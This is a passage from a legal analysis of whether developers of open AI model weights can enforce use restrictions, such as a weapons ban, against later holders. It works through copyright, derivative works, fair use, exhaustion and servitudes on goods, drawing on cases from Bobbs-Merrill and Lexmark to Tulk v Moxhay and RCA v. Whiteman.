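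English law addresses copies in memory more directly, because the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 defines copying to include temporary copies. The EU's Software Directive restricts running a program where that requires copying, but lets a lawful acquirer use the program for its intended purpose unless the contract specifically provides otherwise. That exception for contract terms might give a European developer more scope to enforce a weapons ban than *MDY* does, if a court accepted that weights are a program. The court would still have to decide whether the exception covers a ban on a purpose, as opposed to a limit on copying.

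### Fine-tuned models, adapters and distilled models

The altered weights in the running example infringe if they are a derivative work that the developer did not permit. In *Oracle*, the defendant, Rimini Street, sold support for Oracle's business software and wrote updates that worked only with it. The trial judge held that working only with Oracle's software was enough to make the updates derivative works. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because a derivative work must substantially incorporate the original's protected material, either literally or by copying elements such as a game's plot and characters.

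Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the original model's weights and produces a file with nearly the same structure. If copyright protects the original weights, the fine-tuned model is probably a derivative work.

An *adapter* is a small file of additional numbers that someone trains and loads alongside the original model. It is harder to classify because it is useless without the original weights but need not contain any of them. The court in *Oracle* relied on an earlier case about the Game Genie, a device that changed how Nintendo games behaved by altering data on its way to the console. The device worked only with Nintendo's games, but it was not a derivative work because it incorporated nothing from them. An adapter shared on its own looks similar. However, a holder who merges it into the model and posts the combined file is in the same position as someone who has fine-tuned the weights.

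In *9th Circuit Clarifies Derivative Works of Software*, Meeker (2025) thinks the ruling may change views of the GPL and similar licences, which rely heavily on the idea that combining code creates a derivative work. A developer that wants its pass-on clause to cover adapters has the same problem.

*Distillation* trains a new model on another model's answers. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* argues that this copies behaviour without copying code or weights, and compares it to reverse engineering, which American courts have allowed when the aim was to learn how a program works. The original model's developer could reply that copying need not be literal to infringe, but would then have to identify something in the model's behaviour that copyright protects. That would be difficult because behaviour is hard to distinguish from a method of operation, which copyright does not protect.

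The BLOOM and Stable Diffusion licences treat some distilled models as derivatives anyway, but a licence cannot enlarge the statutory definition. A contributor to *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, suggested defending such terms as contractual duties covering a particular class of models, but a contractual duty requires agreement. The word "distilled" can also be misleading. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made some of its distilled models by fine-tuning other companies' weights on answers from its own model. Those models incorporate the other companies' weights, and Chae and colleagues note that the base models' licences apply to them as well as DeepSeek's MIT licence.

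### Fair use and copyright misuse

American fair use law permits some unlicensed copying. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. A person who designs weapons with a copied model takes all of it and uses it for the kind of task it was built to perform, so purpose and amount favour the developer. The market factor helps a developer less if it charges nothing. A researcher who copies the same model to study its dangers would have a much better defence.

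Henderson and Lemley think that training a new model on an older one's weights or output resembles the transformative use that AI companies claim. A developer could answer that a rival model takes its customers. According to Knobbe Martens' *AI Training and Fair Use*, the court in *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a suit by authors over LLaMA, considered the theory that a model's output could compete with the works it was trained on even without being substantially similar to them. Meta won because the authors had too little evidence of such harm, but a developer that sells access to its models might be able to prove it.

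A separate defence, *copyright misuse*, stops owners from enforcing a copyright while they are using it to gain control that copyright law does not give them. The court in *MDY* did not need to decide whether Blizzard had misused its copyright, and said that the limits of the doctrine were still developing. In the leading case, *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (Fourth Circuit, 1990), a software company's standard licence forbade customers to develop competing software for 99 years. The court refused to enforce the copyright even though the defendants had not agreed to that term.

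This creates a risk for a developer that bans both weapons work and competing models. A ban on weapons work does not suppress competition and is unlikely to be misuse, particularly in the Ninth Circuit, which applies the doctrine narrowly. A ban on competing models is closer to the term in *Lasercomb*. Meta's Llama 2 licence, for example, barred people from using the model or its output to improve other language models. If a court found such a ban to be misuse, the developer could not enforce its copyright against anyone until it had dropped the term and the effects had worn off. Even a weapons designer who never wanted to build a rival model could raise the defence.

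### Remedies

Jacobsen won on appeal but did not get a quick injunction. The Supreme Court had meanwhile decided *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), and the trial judge read it as ending the presumption that infringement causes irreparable harm. Jacobsen argued that Katzer's conduct would delay JMRI's work and waste its volunteers' time, but the judge found no evidence of actual or imminent harm. Goodwin thought that evidence about market share or reputation might have changed the result. Under the *Winter* test, a developer must show that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm itself. The danger a weapon poses to other people counts mainly towards the public interest, which is a separate part of the test.

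Katzer later asked the judge to end the case, arguing that the copied files were too unoriginal for copyright and that Jacobsen had no damages to claim. Proskauer's *Jacobsen v. Katzer open source software project gains key rulings* (2009) explains that he based the first argument on JMRI having taken the data from manufacturers' manuals. The judge accepted neither argument, and the parties settled two months later. JMRI's *Settlement Agreement* (2010) describes a permanent injunction and a payment of $100,000 over 18 months, which did not cover the costs of the six-year dispute.

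Copyright still offers stronger remedies than contract. A court can order the destruction of infringing copies and award either the infringer's profits or *statutory damages*, which do not require proof of loss. Statutory damages normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work, but can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. They do not multiply with the number of copies, so a person who reposts one model a thousand times would usually owe a single award.

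Registration affects which remedies a developer can get. An owner generally cannot recover statutory damages or legal fees for infringement that began before registration, unless it registered within three months of publication. A developer would therefore need to apply soon after release. If the Copyright Office refused registration, the developer could still sue after notifying the Office, but would not qualify for statutory damages. Early registration also creates a presumption that the copyright is valid, as it did for Jacobsen.

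Jacobsen also claimed that Katzer had unlawfully removed *copyright management information*, and the trial judge let that claim go ahead. The DMCA defines this information to include an author's name and the terms for using a work. A first downloader who strips the licence from restricted weights might therefore owe between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation. The developer would have to prove that the downloader removed the licence intentionally and knew, or had reason to know, that doing so would help infringement. A takedown notice is a faster way to deal with the repost itself than any of these claims.

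### A holder without notice and a service user

Unlike contract, copyright gives the developer a claim against a holder who had no notice of the restrictions. Infringement does not depend on knowledge, so a person who downloads unlabelled weights in good faith can still infringe. A court can order that person to stop and delete the files. If they had no reason to know that they were infringing, it can reduce statutory damages to $200. That reduction is normally unavailable to someone whose copy carried a proper copyright notice, so a reposter who removes the notice makes it easier for later holders to claim the reduction. Once the developer writes to a holder, that holder's further copying is no longer innocent. A holder who had notice of the restrictions faces the same claim from the beginning and also risks the higher damages for wilful infringement.

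Someone who uses a model through a company's website copies no weights, and the answers they receive do not contain the model. Using those answers to design a weapon so does not infringe any copyright in the weights, even if the company has no licence. The developer could sue the company for copying the model onto its servers and might get the service shut down.

If the company does have a licence, the developer's position is weaker. The BLOOM and Stable Diffusion licences count hosting as distribution, but under American copyright law distribution means transferring copies, and a host doesn't give its users a copy of the weights. A host that leaves the restrictions out of its user terms has therefore probably only broken a promise to the developer, not infringed copyright.

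## Impression Products v. Lexmark and restrictions after a sale

Publishers attached conditions to their products long before anyone sold software. In 1904 the Bobbs-Merrill Company published the novel *The Castaway*. In a notice under the copyright line, the company set the retail price at $1 and warned that it would treat any cheaper sale as infringement. The New York department store Macy's sold the book for 89 cents.

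Macy's had promised the publisher nothing. It bought about nine-tenths of its copies from wholesalers, who had no duty to make shops respect the price. But Macy's knew about the notice when it bought the books, like the holder with notice in the running example. In *Bobbs-Merrill v. Straus* (1908), the Supreme Court ruled for Macy's. Justice Day reasoned that the publisher had exercised its exclusive right to sell the book when it sold copies at a price that satisfied it. Copyright did not also let the publisher use a notice to control later sales by people it had no contract with.

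The publisher had disclaimed any contract claim, so the Court decided only what the copyright statute meant. Congress adopted the rule in the Copyright Act of 1909, and it is now in Section 109(a), which lets the owner of a lawfully made copy sell it or give it away without the copyright owner's permission.

### Cartridges for a single use

Justice Day declined to say whether patent owners faced the same limit. Later Supreme Court decisions applied a similar rule to patents. From 1992, however, the Federal Circuit let patent owners keep some control over goods they had sold if they clearly stated any restrictions at the time of sale.

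The printer maker Lexmark relied on that approach. It sold toner cartridges at full price with no conditions, or at about 20 per cent off to customers who signed a contract to use the cartridge once and return the empty one only to Lexmark. A microchip stopped these cartridges from working after a refill. Other companies bought the empty cartridges, bypassed the chip, refilled the cartridges and sold them cheaply. These companies had no contract with Lexmark, so in 2010 it sued several of them, including Impression Products, for infringing its patents.

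The Supreme Court ruled against Lexmark. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark International*, Chief Justice Roberts (2017) held that the company gave up its patent rights in each cartridge by selling it, even though the restriction was clear and customers had received a discount for accepting it. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed about cartridges sold in the United States but dissented about those sold abroad.

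The Federal Circuit had reasoned that a sale normally gives the buyer permission to use a patented product, and that the seller can withhold some of that permission. Roberts thought this misunderstood patents. People's right to use and resell what they own doesn't come from patent law. A patent only gives its holder the power to stop them, and a sale ends that power over the item sold, so the seller has no permission to withhold.

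Roberts's other main reason was the burden on trade. He quoted the seventeenth-century judge Edward Coke, who considered a restriction on goods after their sale void because it was "against Trade and Traffique". Roberts gave the example of a garage that repairs and resells used cars, which can operate because it needs to know only that its customers own their cars. If every company that had made a part could keep patent rights in it, the garage would have to investigate them all. Mann recounts in *Federal Circuit loses again* that the Court also cited an estimate that an ordinary smartphone might use 250,000 patented inventions.

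Lexmark could still sue its own customers for breach of contract, but this helped little because it wanted to stop the companies that refilled its cartridges. Mann counted sixteen amicus briefs supporting Lexmark, many from industries that had built their contracts around post-sale restrictions. He expected such arrangements to become much harder to operate.

### A restriction that a licensee passes on

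Roberts also discussed an example much like a pass-on clause. In it, a patent owner licenses a manufacturer to make and sell computers for non-commercial use only, and the manufacturer has each customer sign a promise to comply. If a customer then uses the computer in a business, the only claim is for breach of that promise. Because the manufacturer's sale complied with its licence, it ended the patent owner's patent rights in the computer, just as a sale by the patent owner would have.

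If a manufacturer knowingly sells outside its licence, the patent owner has not authorised the sale and can still sue for infringement. This produces an odd result for a developer with a patent on its model. The developer loses its patent claim against the buyer if a licensee sells a machine containing the model and passes on the weapons ban as instructed, but may keep the claim if the licensee breaks the licence by selling without the ban.

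Courts outside the United States have sometimes given more weight to notice in patent cases. In *National Phonograph v. Menck* (1911), an Australian case, the Privy Council held that a patent owner's restrictions could bind a later buyer who knew of them at the time of purchase. Australia's High Court abandoned that approach in *Calidad v. Seiko Epson* (2020), which also concerned refilled printer cartridges. The earlier approach still applies in England to goods first sold outside the UK and the European Economic Area.

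### Planting a patented seed

Exhaustion applies only to the object that the owner sold. The leading modern authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bowman v. Monsanto Co.* (2013), about soybeans that Monsanto had modified to survive a common weedkiller. Farmers who bought the seed agreed to plant it for one season and not to save any of the harvest for replanting. Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, followed those terms for his main crop. For a riskier second crop each year, he bought cheap beans from a grain elevator, which sold them for food and animal feed. He grew eight crops by planting these beans, spraying the field with the weedkiller, and saving seed from the plants that survived.

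Bowman argued that Monsanto's patents were exhausted when other farmers sold the beans to the elevator, and that planting was the normal way to use a seed. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, answered that exhaustion does not include a right to make new copies. Otherwise Monsanto would be paid for one generation of seed and anyone could produce the rest. She also rejected the argument that the beans had copied themselves, which she called the "blame-the-bean defense". Bowman had to pay $84,456.

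Bowman lost because he had reproduced Monsanto's patented invention, even though Monsanto's agreement did not cover the elevator beans. According to Kagan, he could have eaten the beans, fed them to his animals or resold them, and Monsanto would have had no right to interfere. Under her reasoning, the developer of a patented model could stop a later holder from making more copies, but a buyer could use the purchased copy for anything, including weapons work.

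The U.S. Supreme Court left open what happens when copying is a "necessary but incidental step" in using a product for some other purpose. The copy a computer makes in memory when it runs a model may well fit that description. Kagan pointed to the Copyright Act's rule for such copies, the essential-step defence in Section 117.

### Sending a file makes a new copy

ReDigi, an internet company, tried to build a second-hand market for music files. Its software checked that a user had bought a song lawfully, then moved the file to ReDigi's server in small blocks. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Capitol Records, LLC v. ReDigi Inc* (2018), the whole file never existed on both machines at the same time. The user could then sell the file to someone who downloaded or streamed it. Record companies sued and won $3.5 million and an order to shut the service down.

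ReDigi argued that its customers were only doing what owners of used records had always done. On appeal, the Second Circuit held in an opinion by Judge Pierre Leval (2018) that the service infringed the right to reproduce the recordings. In copyright law, a copy is a physical object that holds the work, so the part of a hard drive that stores a downloaded song is itself the copy, as the law firm Weil explains. When ReDigi's server received the file, it stored the song in a different object, and so did the buyer's computer. ReDigi had therefore made another copy, even if the first was deleted.

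Section 109(a) did not help ReDigi because it limits only the exclusive right to distribute, not the right to reproduce. The court therefore did not need to decide whether ReDigi had also infringed the distribution right, as Justia's *Capitol Records, LLC v. ReDigi Inc* (2018) notes. It accepted that the company had acted in good faith, according to TMCA's *The Second Circuit Shuts Down Application of First Sale Doctrine*. The court also noted that people could put a collection of songs on a cheap thumb drive and sell the drive.

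Open weights almost always spread by copying, as ReDigi's songs did. A later holder who downloads a repost makes a new copy and needs permission for it, even if the reposter got the original lawfully. The holder might have a better fair-use argument than ReDigi, whose sales competed directly with the record companies'.

### Whether a downloader owns the copy

Even for an existing copy, Section 109 protects only its owner. The leading case on software is *Vernor v. Autodesk, Inc.* (2010), a Ninth Circuit opinion by Judge Consuelo Callahan. Timothy Vernor bought used copies of AutoCAD, a design program, from an architecture firm and resold them on eBay. Autodesk's licence to the firm reserved title to the discs, banned transfers without Autodesk's consent, and required the firm to destroy the old version after an upgrade. Vernor had never accepted that licence.

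Vernor won in the trial court but lost on appeal. The Ninth Circuit treats a software user as a licensee rather than an owner if the copyright owner calls the arrangement a licence, significantly restricts transfers and imposes "notable use restrictions". Autodesk's terms met all three conditions, so the architecture firm never owned its copies and could not pass ownership to Vernor. Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Rules on Software Transfers* stresses the ruling's importance to publishers, because a licensee has neither the right to resell nor the essential-step defence.

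*Vernor* shows that a licence can hurt a person who never agreed to it. Autodesk relied on its use restrictions to show that nobody who received a copy owned it, and then objected to Vernor's sales, which fell within copyright's exclusive right to distribute. It did not enforce the use restrictions themselves against him.

A few months later, in *UMG Recordings v. Augusto* (2011), the same court ruled for the reseller. Universal Music had mailed unsolicited promotional discs to critics and radio stations. The discs were labelled as the company's property, licensed for personal use and not for resale. Troy Augusto bought some from shops and online auctions and sold them on eBay. The court held that the recipients had become owners, because Universal had sent the discs without arranging for their return and kept no real control over them. It found that the recipients had not agreed to a licence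 by failing to respond to the label. The court also confirmed that the first sale doctrine applies to gifts.

Giving weights away for free does not by itself let a developer keep control of a copy. In *LifeScan v. Shasta* (2013), the Federal Circuit held that patent exhaustion applies to products given away as well as products sold. The company in that case had given away blood-glucose meters in the hope of selling test strips for them.

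Meta's Llama 4 licence gives a mixed result under *Vernor*. Meta calls it a licence and imposes notable restrictions on use, but it restricts transfer less than Autodesk did, letting people give the model to anyone if they attach the terms. Ownership is easier to argue for a model under plain Apache 2.0, because that licence has no use restrictions. A practitioner warns on vLex that a company's method of distribution and its licence terms can undermine each other. A developer that invites the public to share its files, then argues that nobody owns a copy, is open to that criticism.

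Neither precedent fits a download exactly. Universal sent its discs to critics who hadn't asked for them, whereas a downloader requests the files and may click to accept terms. That difference favours the developer. But Autodesk and Universal supplied physical discs, while a developer that posts weights supplies no object, and the copy is made on a drive the downloader already owns. This seems a strong argument for the downloader, although the Ninth Circuit did not treat World of Warcraft players as owners of the game software on their own computers.

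The pass-on clause would have a small gap if the first downloader owned their copy. They could sell the drive without attaching the ban, which would breach the contract but not infringe copyright. Someone might try to exploit this by copying the weights onto a thousand drives and selling them all. The developer would answer that its permission to copy did not cover copies made for distribution without the terms, so those copies were not lawfully made. A court would probably agree if the licence made that limit clear.

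### Resale of downloads in Europe

European Union law gives more rights to people who buy software by download. In *UsedSoft v. Oracle* (2012), UsedSoft resold licences for Oracle's database software, and its customers downloaded the program from Oracle's own website. The EU's Court of Justice held that Oracle could not use its distribution right to prevent the resale. The court treated the original transaction as a sale because Oracle had authorised the download and granted a right to use the copy for an unlimited period, in return for a fee that reflected the copy's economic value.

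Oracle's contract described the right of use as non-transferable, but the court gave that term no effect. It reasoned that if the label mattered, suppliers could avoid exhaustion by calling every contract a licence. This is nearly the opposite of *Vernor*. The EU court also solved the problem that defeated ReDigi, by treating the second buyer as a lawful acquirer who could make the copies needed to use the program. The first buyer had to make their own copy unusable.

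Most open weights fail this test because nobody pays for them. A developer that sold a permanent copy of a specialised model might satisfy the fee and duration requirements, but the buyer would still have to show that weights are a computer program. That matters because of *Tom Kabinet* (2019), a case about a Dutch website that resold e-books. The Court of Justice held that supplying an e-book by download is a communication to the public, not a distribution, so the publisher's rights continue afterwards. It distinguished *UsedSoft* because a special directive governs software. It also noted that digital copies do not wear out, so second-hand e-books would compete with new ones more strongly than used paper books do.

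Weights could be classed as data, because they do nothing until a program loads them, or as a program, because unlike a novel they exist to make a computer perform a task. A developer that calls its weights a program to strengthen its copyright claim would also strengthen the case for exhaustion in Europe.

Even under *UsedSoft*, some restrictions may still bind a second buyer. When the case returned to Germany, the Federal Court of Justice (2013) looked to the original licence to decide what use the program was intended for. A developer could argue that a weapons ban also defines the intended use, though a ban fits that idea less easily than a limit on the number of users does.

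### A drive and a download

Suppose copyright protects a model's weights, and the developer sells them outright on a drive to an engineering company in the United States. There is no Autodesk-style licence, but a notice on the drive's case forbids weapons work. The company later sells the drive to a weapons designer, who runs the model.

The company can make that sale without permission because it owns a lawfully made copy. The notice does not limit the company's right to resell, just as the notice in *The Castaway* did not. The company should not keep a backup, since its right to hold one ends when it gives up the drive. American law treats rental separately from sale, so if weights count as a program, the company also could not rent out the drive for profit.

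The designer then owns the drive, so the essential-step defence allows the designer to run the model and make any adaptation needed to run it. Designing a weapon infringes no exclusive right under copyright, and the designer has no contract with the developer. Neither copyright nor contract law therefore binds the designer to the weapons ban, even though the notice was on the drive.

If a court decided that weights are data, the sale of the drive would still be lawful, but the designer would lose the essential-step defence. The designer could argue that selling a working model implies permission to run it. In *Bowman*, Kagan suggested that a farmer who bought seed without an express licence might have an implied right to grow one crop.

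Now suppose the company downloads the weights from the developer's official page after clicking to accept the ban and a pass-on clause. This first copy is lawful, but it is uncertain whether the company owns it, for the reasons that separate *Vernor* from *Augusto*. The company then sends the file to the designer over the internet. Section 109 does not protect this step, even if the company immediately deletes its own file, because the designer's computer makes a new copy.

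The transfer is therefore lawful only if the developer's licence allows it. If the company attaches the ban as the licence requires, the designer gets an authorised copy with the developer's terms, and probably has to accept a licence containing the ban. If the company leaves the ban out, it probably infringes copyright by distributing the weights, and the designer infringes by downloading them. The designer's essential-step defence also becomes doubtful. The weapons work itself is still not infringement, but a court could order the designer to delete the files.

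The company could avoid making a new copy by handing over the drive on which it first saved the download. If the company owned that copy, its customer would then be in nearly the same position as the buyer of the ready-loaded drive. The outcome changes again if the company has fine-tuned the model, because section 117 lets the owner of a copy make some adaptations for personal use but not transfer them without the copyright owner's authorisation.

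### The policy against restrictions that travel

Exhaustion seldom lifts restrictions on someone who downloads copyrighted weights, because the download creates a new copy. If neither copyright nor a patent covers the weights, the developer has no exclusive right for a sale to exhaust. The holder then does not need exhaustion, and the developer needs another way to bind people who never agreed to the restrictions.

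Roberts's reasons would then count against the developer. A model on a public website may combine weights from several earlier models, whose developers each banned a different list of uses. If every ban bound every later holder, a company that wanted to use the model would have to trace all the earlier models it came from, much as the garage would have to investigate each part of a car. The company could not rely on the terms posted with the latest version, because somebody earlier in the chain might have removed a restriction.

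A developer can make three arguments in response. Checking a file's history can be easier than finding the patents in a car, at least when the people who altered the model kept its records. A weapons ban might justify more inconvenience than Lexmark's restriction did, because it protects the public rather than sales of new cartridges. Older cases often explain exhaustion by saying that the owner has already had its reward, which fits poorly when the developer was never paid. *Augusto* and *LifeScan* weaken that last argument, because both applied the doctrine to free goods.

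The public benefit is the developer's best answer, but it supports a rule for a few dangerous uses better than a general power to restrict goods. A general power would let a developer enforce a ban on using its model to run a power grid, but it would also let a publisher fix the price of a novel. A developer that asked a court to recognise a servitude on goods would have to explain how the court could allow the ban without also allowing the price-fixing.

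## RCA v. Whiteman, Lord Strathcona and restrictions attached to goods

Land law lets some private restrictions bind later owners who never agreed to them. If the same rule applied to movable things, a developer could argue that its ban on using the weights for weapons binds every later holder. English and American courts have heard similar arguments about ships, tobacco and phonograph records, and have mostly rejected them.

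### A garden in Leicester Square

In 1808 a landowner named Tulk sold the garden in the middle of Leicester Square, London, and kept several of the surrounding houses. The buyer, Elms, promised on behalf of himself and later owners to keep the garden open and free of buildings. After several more sales the garden came to Moxhay, who claimed the right to build on it. His deed contained no such promise, but he admitted that he knew about Elms's promise when he bought the garden.

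In the High Court of Chancery's *Tulk v Moxhay* (1848), Lord Cottenham upheld an injunction against Moxhay. Moxhay's lawyer had argued that this kind of promise did not pass with the land, and that knowing about it made no difference. Cottenham thought the question was whether a buyer who knew of the seller's contract could use the land in a way that broke it. If buyers could do that, he reasoned, nobody could safely sell part of their land, because a later owner might make the rest worthless. The restriction would also have lowered the price paid by the original buyer, Elms, so it would be unfair if he could resell the land for more the next day to someone who was free of it.

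Neither reason applies easily to open weights. The first downloader pays nothing whether or not the licence contains a weapons ban, so nobody profits by escaping the ban. Misuse of one copy also doesn't damage the developer's own copy.

Later courts added requirements. *Restrictive covenants*, a guide by the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, explains that the promise must be negative and must benefit land that the person enforcing it has kept. The barrister Gasztowicz points out that these requirements match the facts of *Tulk* but formed no part of Cottenham's reasoning. They can prevent even a public body from enforcing a promise. In *London County Council v Allen* (1914), a builder had promised the council not to build on land it wanted for a road. A later owner built there, and the Court of Appeal would not hold her to the promise because the council had no nearby land that benefited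 from it.

A weapons ban is negative, so it would meet the first requirement. A pass-on clause requires the holder to act, so a developer would have to redraft it as a ban on sharing the weights without the terms. The requirement of nearby land has no obvious equivalent for a file.

### A chartered ship and packets of tobacco

The attempt to extend this approach to goods began with *De Mattos v Gibson* (1858). A lender took a mortgage on a ship, knowing that the owner had already hired it out to a charterer. The lender later tried to take possession of the ship and divert it to another port for sale. The charterer asked the court to stop this.

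Lord Justice Knight Bruce thought "reason and justice" generally supported the charterer. Under his principle, someone who acquires property "by gift or purchase", knowing that the previous owner made a contract with someone else about its use, must not materially damage that other party by using the property inconsistently with the contract. The charterer won a temporary injunction but lost at the full hearing. The marine insurer UK P&I says in its review of the law, *How mortgagees' rights of enforcement are affected by charter and b/l committments*, that the charterer lost only because the shipowner could not pay for repairs and so could not have finished the voyage anyway.

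This principle would appeal to a developer because it covers gifts as well as sales and seems to fit the holder with notice. But the charterer had hired the ship to use it, whereas the developer doesn't want to use the holder's copy. The developer would also have to show that the weapons work caused the developer material damage.

The courts would not apply the principle to prices. In *Taddy v Sterious* (1904), a tobacco manufacturer attached minimum prices to its packets, with a statement that anyone who accepted the goods contracted with it to observe those prices. A shopkeeper who knew of these terms bought the tobacco through a wholesaler and sold it for less. The judge held that such conditions do not run with goods, even when the buyer has notice of them. The manufacturer's statement was an early version of Meta's clause about agreement by use.

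MacCormack's *Privity of Contract* (1960), a case note in the Sydney Law Review, argues that the price cases do not contradict Knight Bruce's principle, because a minimum price restricts what people charge for a thing, not how they use it. On that view, *Taddy* would not rule out a ban on using model weights for weapons.

The principle had its greatest success in the Privy Council's decision in *Lord Strathcona Steamship Co., Ltd. v. Dominion Coal Co., Ltd* (1925). In 1914, the Dominion Coal Company chartered a ship for ten years. The ship then changed hands several times, and the company that acquired it in 1920 would not honour the charter. The Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Canada, held the new owner to it.

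MacCormack found it impossible to tell which of the Privy Council's reasons were essential. The Privy Council adopted Knight Bruce's principle, but it also relied on the fact that the new owner had accepted the ship subject to the charter. That acceptance made the company a *constructive trustee*, someone the law treats as holding property for another's benefit. The Privy Council also said that a person who wants an injunction must still have an interest in the thing, but it didn't explain what kind of interest a charterer has that a tobacco manufacturer lacks. The holder with notice has not accepted the weights subject to any restriction, so a developer would need Knight Bruce's principle to be enough by itself.

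In *Port Line Ltd v Ben Line Steamers Ltd* (1958), an English judge refused to follow *Lord Strathcona*. Port Line had chartered a ship from its owner, Silver Line, which then sold the ship to Ben Line and hired it back for the rest of the charter. Ben Line knew about the charter but had never read it. During the Suez crisis, the government took over the ship for about three months and paid Ben Line compensation, which Port Line claimed.

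Mr Justice Diplock rejected the claim and said that *Strathcona* was wrongly decided. He added that even if it was right, it applied only where the buyer had actual knowledge of the charterer's rights at the time of the purchase, and it entitled the charterer only to an order against inconsistent use. MacCormack thought this narrow reading would have been enough to decide the case, since Port Line wanted money, not an order about how Ben Line used the ship.

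### What remains of the English rule

*Port Line* left the question open because Diplock was sitting as a trial judge, whose rulings do not bind higher courts. The Court of Appeal cited *De Mattos* in a ship mortgage case in 2003. UK P&I advises that a lender may have to respect an earlier charter it knew about, but is probably not bound by one it didn't know about.

In *The Law Debenture Trust Corporation v Ural Caspian Oil Corp Ltd*, a 1992 case about company shares, the High Court held that the burden of agreements about the shares did not simply pass to whoever acquired them. ICLR's *Law Debenture Trust Corpn v Ural Caspian Oil Corpn Ltd* records that the Court of Appeal reversed the decision. The reversal did not help the claimant, because the court held that a transfer intended to defeat someone's rights does not in itself give that person a claim.

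A person who knowingly takes part in a seller's breach of contract may be liable in tort. For example, Maitland Chambers' *Disposals in breach of contractual rights* describes a 1949 ruling against traders who bought new cars from people who had promised not to resell them. But that liability comes from the trader's own conduct, so it would not pass to an innocent person who later bought the car.

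In England, a developer could reasonably hope for at most an injunction against a holder who knew of the weapons ban before taking the weights. To grant one, a court would have to extend a doubtful rule about ships to files. On Diplock's reading, a warning letter sent after the holder took the weights would be too late.

### Two bandleaders and a record label

In the 1930s, hundreds of American radio stations played records instead of paying musicians to perform. The performers who sued to stop this included Fred Waring and Paul Whiteman, who led two of the best-known dance orchestras. Mostly IP History's *Fred Waring and the Pennsylvanian Litigation* (2018) explains that the performers divided the country between them. Waring sued in Pennsylvania and Whiteman in New York, while two other bandleaders brought a case in California that ended in consent decrees.

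Waring's orchestra earned $13,500 for each weekly broadcast sponsored by the Ford Motor Company. It had received $250 for each recording it made for the Victor Talking Machine Company, and the records sold for 75 cents. Victor had labelled them "Not licensed for radio broadcast" at Waring's request. A Philadelphia station, WDAS, bought one and played it on the air. The station had paid for the right to broadcast the songs, but federal copyright law at the time gave performers no rights in their performances.

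In *Waring v. WDAS Broadcasting Station, Inc* (1937), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld an injunction against the station. The court first held that the orchestra's quality gave it a property right in its performances under state law. It then considered whether a label banning broadcasts of the records could preserve that right after they had gone on sale, and saw no reason for an absolute rule against restrictions on goods. A restriction might fail if it restrained trade or was merely capricious, or if nobody could detect a breach. The broadcasting ban served a useful purpose, and any breach would be public knowledge at once. The court contrasted this with the use of records in private homes, which the label did not restrict.

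The court cited *Equitable Servitudes on Chattels* (1928), in which Harvard law professor Zechariah Chafee suggested that modern business might justify a limited departure from the free transfer of goods, just as modern needs had produced new restrictions on land. The court also gave two reasons that did not depend on servitudes: Waring had never owned the records, so in a sense he was only limiting the use of his performance, and the station was competing unfairly with his orchestra. One judge agreed with the result only because of the unfair competition.

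The facts in Whiteman's case favored the restriction even more. The later records carried a label that allowed only non-commercial use on phonographs in homes. The manufacturer, RCA, had also made its New York dealer agree to resell them only for that purpose. W.B.O. Broadcasting Corporation bought records from this dealer every week and broadcast them. The court assumed that W.B.O. knew about both the label and the dealer's promise, so W.B.O. was a holder with notice, and the dealer's promise was very like a pass-on clause.

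RCA and Whiteman still lost. In *RCA Mfg. Co. v. Whiteman* (1940), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit assumed that Whiteman initially had a property right in his performances under state law. But that right only let him prevent copying, and W.B.O. had copied nothing. Hand also held that the right ended when the records went on sale, whatever the label said. Otherwise, performers could distribute their work to the public and keep partial control of it for ever, which Hand thought contrary to the whole policy of copyright.

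Without that right, RCA could rely only on a restriction attached to the discs. Hand said that restrictions on goods after an outright sale are "at least prima facie invalid" and need some exceptional justification. Once the performance was no longer protected, anyone who heard a record could copy it and broadcast the copy, so he thought it absurd to forbid the record's owner to broadcast the original.

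Hand acknowledged that the broadcasts were unlawful in Pennsylvania, where people could also hear them. But he refused to grant an injunction because none could cover only the listeners in that state. A court enforcing a servitude against the person who runs a model would not have this difficulty, since it could order that person to stop. It would be harder to draft an order against someone who reposts the weights on a website that people use everywhere.

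In *Capitol Records v. Mercury Records* (1955), with Hand dissenting, the same court held that under New York law, selling records no longer ended the right to prevent copying. The decision removed one basis for *Whiteman* but did not affect Hand's objection to servitudes.

A developer who relied on *Waring* would still lack the state property right that Waring himself had, which copyright law did not displace. Under Section 301(a), a state court probably could not create a new right to stop people copying weights, so any servitude it recognized would have to restrict only uses, such as weapons work.

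### Notice and the cost of finding out

Buyers could easily see the notice on the record labels. Some model file formats can also store a licence entry beside the weights, but a converted file may lack it. Even the courts in *Tulk* and *Waring* bound only people who had notice of the restriction, which rules out a claim against a holder who had none.

Land and ships have public registers that a buyer can check. In *Property, Contract, and Verification* (2002), Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argue that this ability to check mainly explains why the law accepts some property rights and refuses others. If several people have rights in one thing, anyone who deals with it needs a reasonably easy way to verify who holds which right. On this view, a servitude on goods is acceptable in principle, but a developer needs to give later holders a practical way to check for it.

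A register of model files would be easy to build but unreliable. It could list each file's *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, so that a holder could look up the terms for an unlabelled copy. But any change to the file produces a different hash, so a compressed or fine-tuned model would not match the entry for the original. Most later holders have models that someone has altered.

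If the servitude bound only people who actually knew of the ban, no register would be needed. Glen Robinson's *Personal Property Servitudes* (2004) supports a similar rule. Robinson argues that courts have no good reason to be generally hostile to restrictions on goods, at least if buyers have notice, and that they should deal with particular harms, such as harm to competition, as they arise.

Merrill and Smith's objection to custom-made property rights applies to goods as well. In *Optimal Standardization in the Law of Property* (2000), they imagine an owner who sells somebody the right to use a watch on Mondays. Every buyer of a second-hand watch would then have to wonder whether someone else held such a right. A rule that binds only buyers who know of a restriction reduces the need to check, but it gives companies a reason not to read model cards, since a company that reads them ends up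 with more duties than one that doesn't. A court could treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but it would then have to decide how much checking it expects.

Merrill and Smith accept a few standard forms, so their argument is strong against Meta's long list of banned uses but much weaker against a single weapons ban worded the same for every model.

### Future uses and the developer's interest

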